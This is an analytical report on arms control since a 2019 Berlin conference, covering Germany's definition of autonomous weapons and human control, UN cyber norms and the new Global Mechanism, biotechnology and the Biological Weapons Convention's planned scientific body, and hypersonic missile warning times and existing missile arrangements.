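Germany now wants a stronger legal instrument than it did in 2019. According to Fersen, a critic of the government's policy, it has supported a binding CCW protocol since 2024. But it wants to prohibit only fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. In April 2026 the government told parliament that it distinguishes these from automated functions and from autonomous functions under human control.

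The Ministry of Defence put an artificial intelligence policy into force on 9 April and released a public version in August. In a footnote agreed with the Foreign Office, the ministry defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is meant primarily to use lethal force against people alone, and that perceives, assesses, decides, acts and learns without any human influence or control. A weapon must meet all these conditions, so a drone that hunts tanks on its own would apparently fall outside the definition, even though it would kill their crews. The definition clearly resembles China's of 2018.

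The ministry also distinguished human control from human interaction, and wrote that not every use of a weapon requires a person to take part. Less human involvement may be needed in air combat or at sea than in a city. Germany and France consider human judgement sufficient if people understand the system, validate its rules of use, review its legality, and set the mission's goal, target types, duration and area.

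The ministry has defined human control, as Dahlmann and Dickow asked, but its standard is looser than the one they described. An operator who sets the limits of a mission and then loses contact with the drone can no longer change what it does. The limits would confine a flash war to a certain area but would not slow it down, and a one-hour time limit would not prevent an escalation that takes two minutes. As for dignity, the machine would choose the individual target from a category chosen by a person.

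Specialists disagree about the change. Frank Sauer, whose work with Jürgen Altmann on escalation was cited by Dahlmann and Dickow in 2019, welcomed the new policy in a July 2026 article with Vanessa Vohs. Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a group critical of the armed forces, found no clear restrictions in it. The Bundeswehr (2026) tells the public that people will continue to make the important decisions. That is compatible with the policy only if the important decision is launching a mission, not each strike within it. Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen* that Germany has also been pressing for more leeway in the international talks.

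The government faces some pressure to tighten its rules. Marxsen argued in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) that human control still needs a more precise definition and that Germany should work hard for international regulation. In November the Left party asked parliament to commit the government to a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Bundestag, *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026). In December Ralf Stegner, a member of parliament from Maas's party, the Social Democrats, demanded clearer rules for the armed forces' use of such weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026).

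## The sessions on cyber, biotechnology and missiles

On the other three subjects Maas proposed nothing as ambitious as a ban. He wanted norms, expert advice and dialogue.

### Cyber operations

Maas predicted that countries would fight the next war with "megabits and megabytes" as well as with bombs. Older methods of arms control are poorly suited to such weapons. Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed a missile launcher, but a government that deletes a malicious program in front of them may still have a copy. It would also be reluctant to show them the program, because many such programs exploit a flaw in somebody else's software, and the owner would repair the flaw after learning of it. A limit on the number of programs would mean little, since a program that can disable thousands of computers may disable none after a routine software update.

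Attackers are also hard to identify, because they can work through computers in other countries or imitate another group's methods. Nakamitsu warned in Berlin that assigning responsibility is difficult both politically and technically, and that this could cause unintended escalation. A government may hit the wrong country if it retaliates quickly, or never respond if it waits for proof. Even a government with good evidence may not want to publish it, because that could reveal how its intelligence services work.

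Some rules for cyberspace existed by 2019. In 2015 a UN expert group had agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. The OSCE, to which both the United States and Russia belong, had confidence-building measures for cyberspace. Liechtenstein calls the OSCE the only international organisation with politically binding measures of this kind.

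The next UN expert group ended without agreement in 2017. A year later the General Assembly created two bodies to continue the work in parallel. The United States sponsored a group of 25 governmental experts, and Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member. Russia wanted new binding rules, while the United States and its allies thought states should first apply existing law and norms. Nakamitsu said the UN had hoped to merge the two processes but had not managed it, and urged governments to take both seriously.

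Maas suggested starting from three common interests. He argued that no country could want cyberattacks to bring down world trade, paralyse its banks or endanger international aviation. Governments could work from there towards universal standards. He thought that the UN and the OSCE already provided the forums, and that only "sincere political will" was missing.

But a government may steal from a bank even if it needs the banking system. In 2016 hackers stole 81 million dollars from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment orders, and American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer. North Korea had little access to the world's banks, so it had little to lose if people trusted them less. In 2017, two years after the norm on critical infrastructure was agreed, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and disrupted the container shipping company Maersk.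 The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Maas was right that governments lacked will more than they lacked forums, but he did not say how they should respond when somebody broke a norm.

Both UN bodies agreed on final reports in 2021. A second working group followed, and in July 2025 its members decided to replace the temporary talks with a standing forum, the Global Mechanism. It is the first permanent UN forum on the subject since discussions began in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* (2026). Nakamitsu chaired the opening meeting on 30 March 2026, where members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador to succeed her as chair (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)). The first substantive session took place that July. Nakamitsu's office, UNODA, scheduled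 the first meetings of the two thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

The new forum has not settled the disagreement that led the General Assembly to create two bodies in 2018. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) explains that the forum took over the eleven voluntary norms and works by consensus. In July the Russian delegation again called for legally binding agreements (namib.online, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026).

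Modest results are more likely. EU Cyber Direct expects the members to work out how the norms apply to ransomware and to turn a directory of national contacts into a working channel for crises. Such a channel would ease the attribution problem a little, because an official who suspects another country could ask it before retaliating, although a guilty government could deny responsibility.

A permanent forum also lacks the closing date that pushed earlier groups to agree on a text. The Global Mechanism holds a review conference at the end of each five-year cycle, but this puts much less pressure on its members. They have not followed Maas's advice to work alongside researchers and industry. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that first applied to take part. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason.

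### Biotechnology

*Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin 2019), the study that SIPRI launched at the conference, examined how 3D printing, artificial intelligence and robotics could weaken existing controls on biological weapons. These controls depend partly on practical obstacles. Making such a weapon requires equipment, data and skilled people, and the authorities may notice when someone tries to obtain them.

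3D printing complicates the control of equipment because a supplier can send the plans for a part as a digital file for the recipient to print, instead of shipping a crate that customs officers can inspect. Many countries already required export licences for the plans of equipment on their control lists, but enforcement was weaker than for physical goods. No international control dealt specifically with printers for biological material.

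Artificial intelligence can do some of the analysis that used to require specialists. It also depends on large collections of biological data, which outsiders may steal or manipulate. Brockmann and colleagues found that companies and governments holding genetic data had barely begun to consider the danger to privacy, let alone to biosecurity.

Robots reduce the number of trained staff a laboratory needs. Some automated laboratories also run experiments for customers who order online and never enter the building, which leaves fewer colleagues who might notice something odd. Brockmann and colleagues wanted governments to discuss cybersecurity standards and customer screening for these services.

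They also warned against exaggerating the risk, because automation covers only part of the work, most people still lacked the expertise for the rest, and the same technologies can help health authorities detect an outbreak and trace its origin. This warning was reasonable in 2019, but it rested largely on the scarcity of expertise, which artificial intelligence has since changed. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC's working group, told delegates about recent reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Shaw and colleagues wrote that advanced systems, especially when combined with remotely operated laboratories, may make biological design feel less like specialised knowledge, but that nobody should pretend that engineering a pandemic would be easy.

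The BWC's central ban covers biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever method produced them, so the new techniques did not create a loophole in it. The convention is vaguer about research than about development, but its main weakness in 2019 was that its members had poor means of following the science. The convention's secretariat had three employees, and unpaid contributions had forced members to shorten a meeting in 2018. Scientific reviews relied on papers that governments chose to submit, and the same few governments submitted most of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, had a scientific advisory board of 25 experts who served in a personal capacity.

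Maas promised in Berlin that Germany would work for "a permanent body of experts and scientists" under the BWC, to identify risks and advise governments. *Bio Plus X* also recommends such a body, modelled on the chemical weapons board. The agreement is not surprising, since the Foreign Office had paid for the study, but other experts had already argued for the idea. The body would not fill the larger gap in the convention, because scientists who advise on new techniques cannot inspect laboratories or catch governments that cheat.

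By early December 2026 the scientific mechanism still did not exist, although its design was nearly complete. The BWC's members had agreed in principle in 2022 to set it up and asked a working group to recommend how. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the mechanism would consist of a review group open to all member states and a smaller reporting committee of experts. Delegates agreed in February that regular membership contributions would fund the experts on the committee (CBW Events 2026). In August they agreed that the review group would report every year.

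The working group missed a chance to finish in December 2025 (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). In August 2026 it met for five of its ten remaining working days. By the end of that week delegates had settled 93.5% of the draft, as Richard Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

That figure overstates the level of agreement, because it includes passages that delegates had accepted only informally. On the first morning in August, some of them had reopened such passages, which visibly frustrated Meyer. Even formally agreed paragraphs are not binding if delegates fail to agree on the whole text.

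The difficulties arise mainly because the advisory mechanism is part of a package with a second mechanism, for international cooperation in peaceful biology, and have little to do with scientific advice. Cooperation raises an old dispute about export controls, in which importing countries want to be able to challenge the refusal of a licence and exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but he also records American resistance, for example to accepting money from donors that are not members of the convention, such as the European Union.

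Delegates have postponed deciding how far the new bodies must work by consensus. If the scientific experts had to agree unanimously, a single member could keep an unwelcome finding out of a report. At a meeting that UNIDIR helped organise in August, people with experience of other advisory bodies recommended recording dissenting views openly instead.

The working group's last session was due to begin on 7 December (UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). Meyer wanted any agreement to be ready for the 2027 review conference, since the following one is not until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

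### Missiles

A hypersonic missile flies at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) or faster. Maas said manoeuvrable missiles of this kind "barely leave time for considered human responses" and mentioned Russia's Avangard, which was due to enter service that year.

At the height where such weapons fly, sound travels at about 300 metres per second, so Mach 5 is about 1.5 kilometres per second. A missile at that speed covers 1,500 kilometres in just under 17 minutes. An ordinary cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes 100 minutes.

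Long-range ballistic missiles have flown much faster than Mach 5 for decades. Avangard is a glide vehicle, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide without an engine. According to Deep Cuts' *Escalation risks of Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024), such vehicles do not arrive significantly sooner than existing ballistic missiles on a low trajectory. The more important change is that the defender sees them later and knows less about them at that point.

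Ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it can detect a glider flying at 40 kilometres only once it is within about 800 kilometres. At Mach 10, or 3 kilometres per second, the glider covers this distance in about four and a half minutes. If the operators need one minute to confirm the detection and another to reach the head of government, two and a half minutes remain for a decision. The same radar could detect a typical ballistic missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres more than ten minutes before impact, because the missile climbs to a height of several hundred kilometres.

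Once a ballistic missile's engine has stopped, the missile follows a predictable curve, so the defender can also calculate where it will land. But a glider can turn, as Borrie, Dowler and Podvig (2019) explain in *Hypersonic Weapons*, the UN study that Nakamitsu recommended to the conference. Several cities and military bases may therefore appear to be in danger until late in the glider's flight.

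Satellites can detect the heat of a launch, so a country that has them gets earlier warning of an attack. But it normally waits for radar to confirm the warning, and with a glider that confirmation comes late. Deep Cuts therefore finds a greater risk of accidental escalation, but calls much of the alarm about glide vehicles unwarranted because they should not make it easier to destroy another country's nuclear forces. Maas's warning was sound for a government that depends on radar, but he did not mention that leaders had lived with very short warning times since the Cold War.

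Four arrangements covered missiles in March 2019. Maitre (2020), in *What prospects for arms and missile control*, describes how they developed.

| Arrangement | Participants | Main requirement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States and Russia | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | About to end |
| New START (2010) | United States and Russia | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | Did not bind any other country |
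| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 states | Restraint in exporting missile technology | Did not limit a member's own missiles |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | About 140 states | Advance notice of launches, annual declarations | Voluntary, and for ballistic missiles only |

New START counted the intercontinental rockets that carry Avangard, so the weapon Maas named was partly regulated. But China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea took part in none of the four arrangements. Nakamitsu reminded the conference that the UN had no process on missiles, although the pursuit of hypersonic weapons had taken on "an unsettling arms-racing character".

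Maas therefore proposed a global Missile Dialogue Initiative and told the experts in the room that they could form its backbone. It got started sooner than his other proposals. Seven months later he opened its first meeting, held at the Foreign Office on 17 and 18 October (Podvig's *Missiles and stability in Europe* (2019)). The Foreign Office supported the initiative, and IISS, which had been responsible for the cyber theme in March, ran it as a three-year project (VCDNP (2019)). Its advisory board included Wolfgang Ischinger, then head of the Munich Security Conference, and Katarzyna Kubiak of the European Leadership Network (European Leadership Network's *ELN at the Missile Dialogue Initiative* (2019)).

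In *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, Maas (2019) welcomed Chinese, Russian, Indian, Pakistani, European, American and Middle Eastern perspectives, a better mix than the surviving accounts show for the March conference. He wanted the initiative to be a "clearing house" for ideas and hoped it might one day contribute to a new arms control regime. He promised that the meetings would not take place behind closed doors. Openness makes it easier for others to use the results, but officials from rival countries tend to speak more frankly in private.

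The initiative produced research and discussion, but no agreement between governments is known to have come from it. One of its papers, by Amy Nelson and T. X. Hammes, dealt with the growing likelihood that drone and cruise missile technology would spread in the Asia-Pacific region (INSS's *Missile Defense*). The project was still running in May 2022, managed by Timothy Wright of IISS. Wright (2022) calls it "Track 1.5", meaning that officials take part informally alongside independent experts. It is unclear whether the project continued after its three years.

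In 2026 there was still no binding multilateral agreement on missiles. The Hague Code had grown to 145 states, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCOC Newsletter* (2026). In May researchers from IISS, SIPRI and FRS, three of the four institutes from the Berlin conference, told diplomats in Vienna that existing rules were difficult to apply to glide vehicles. One of them, Kolja Brockmann, was also lead author of *Bio Plus X*. The UN gap that Nakamitsu described has narrowed slightly, because a working group on preventing an arms race in outer space, which meets until 2028, is expected to discuss missiles that destroy satellites.

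Governments have meanwhile been building and firing more missiles. India tested a hypersonic anti-ship glider in April 2026. The Foundation for Strategic Research cites an estimate that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war that began in February. Germany is also developing long-range weapons. In March it held talks with Britain on a family of stealth cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons with ranges of more than 2,000 kilometres. The UK government expects them to enter service in the 2030s.
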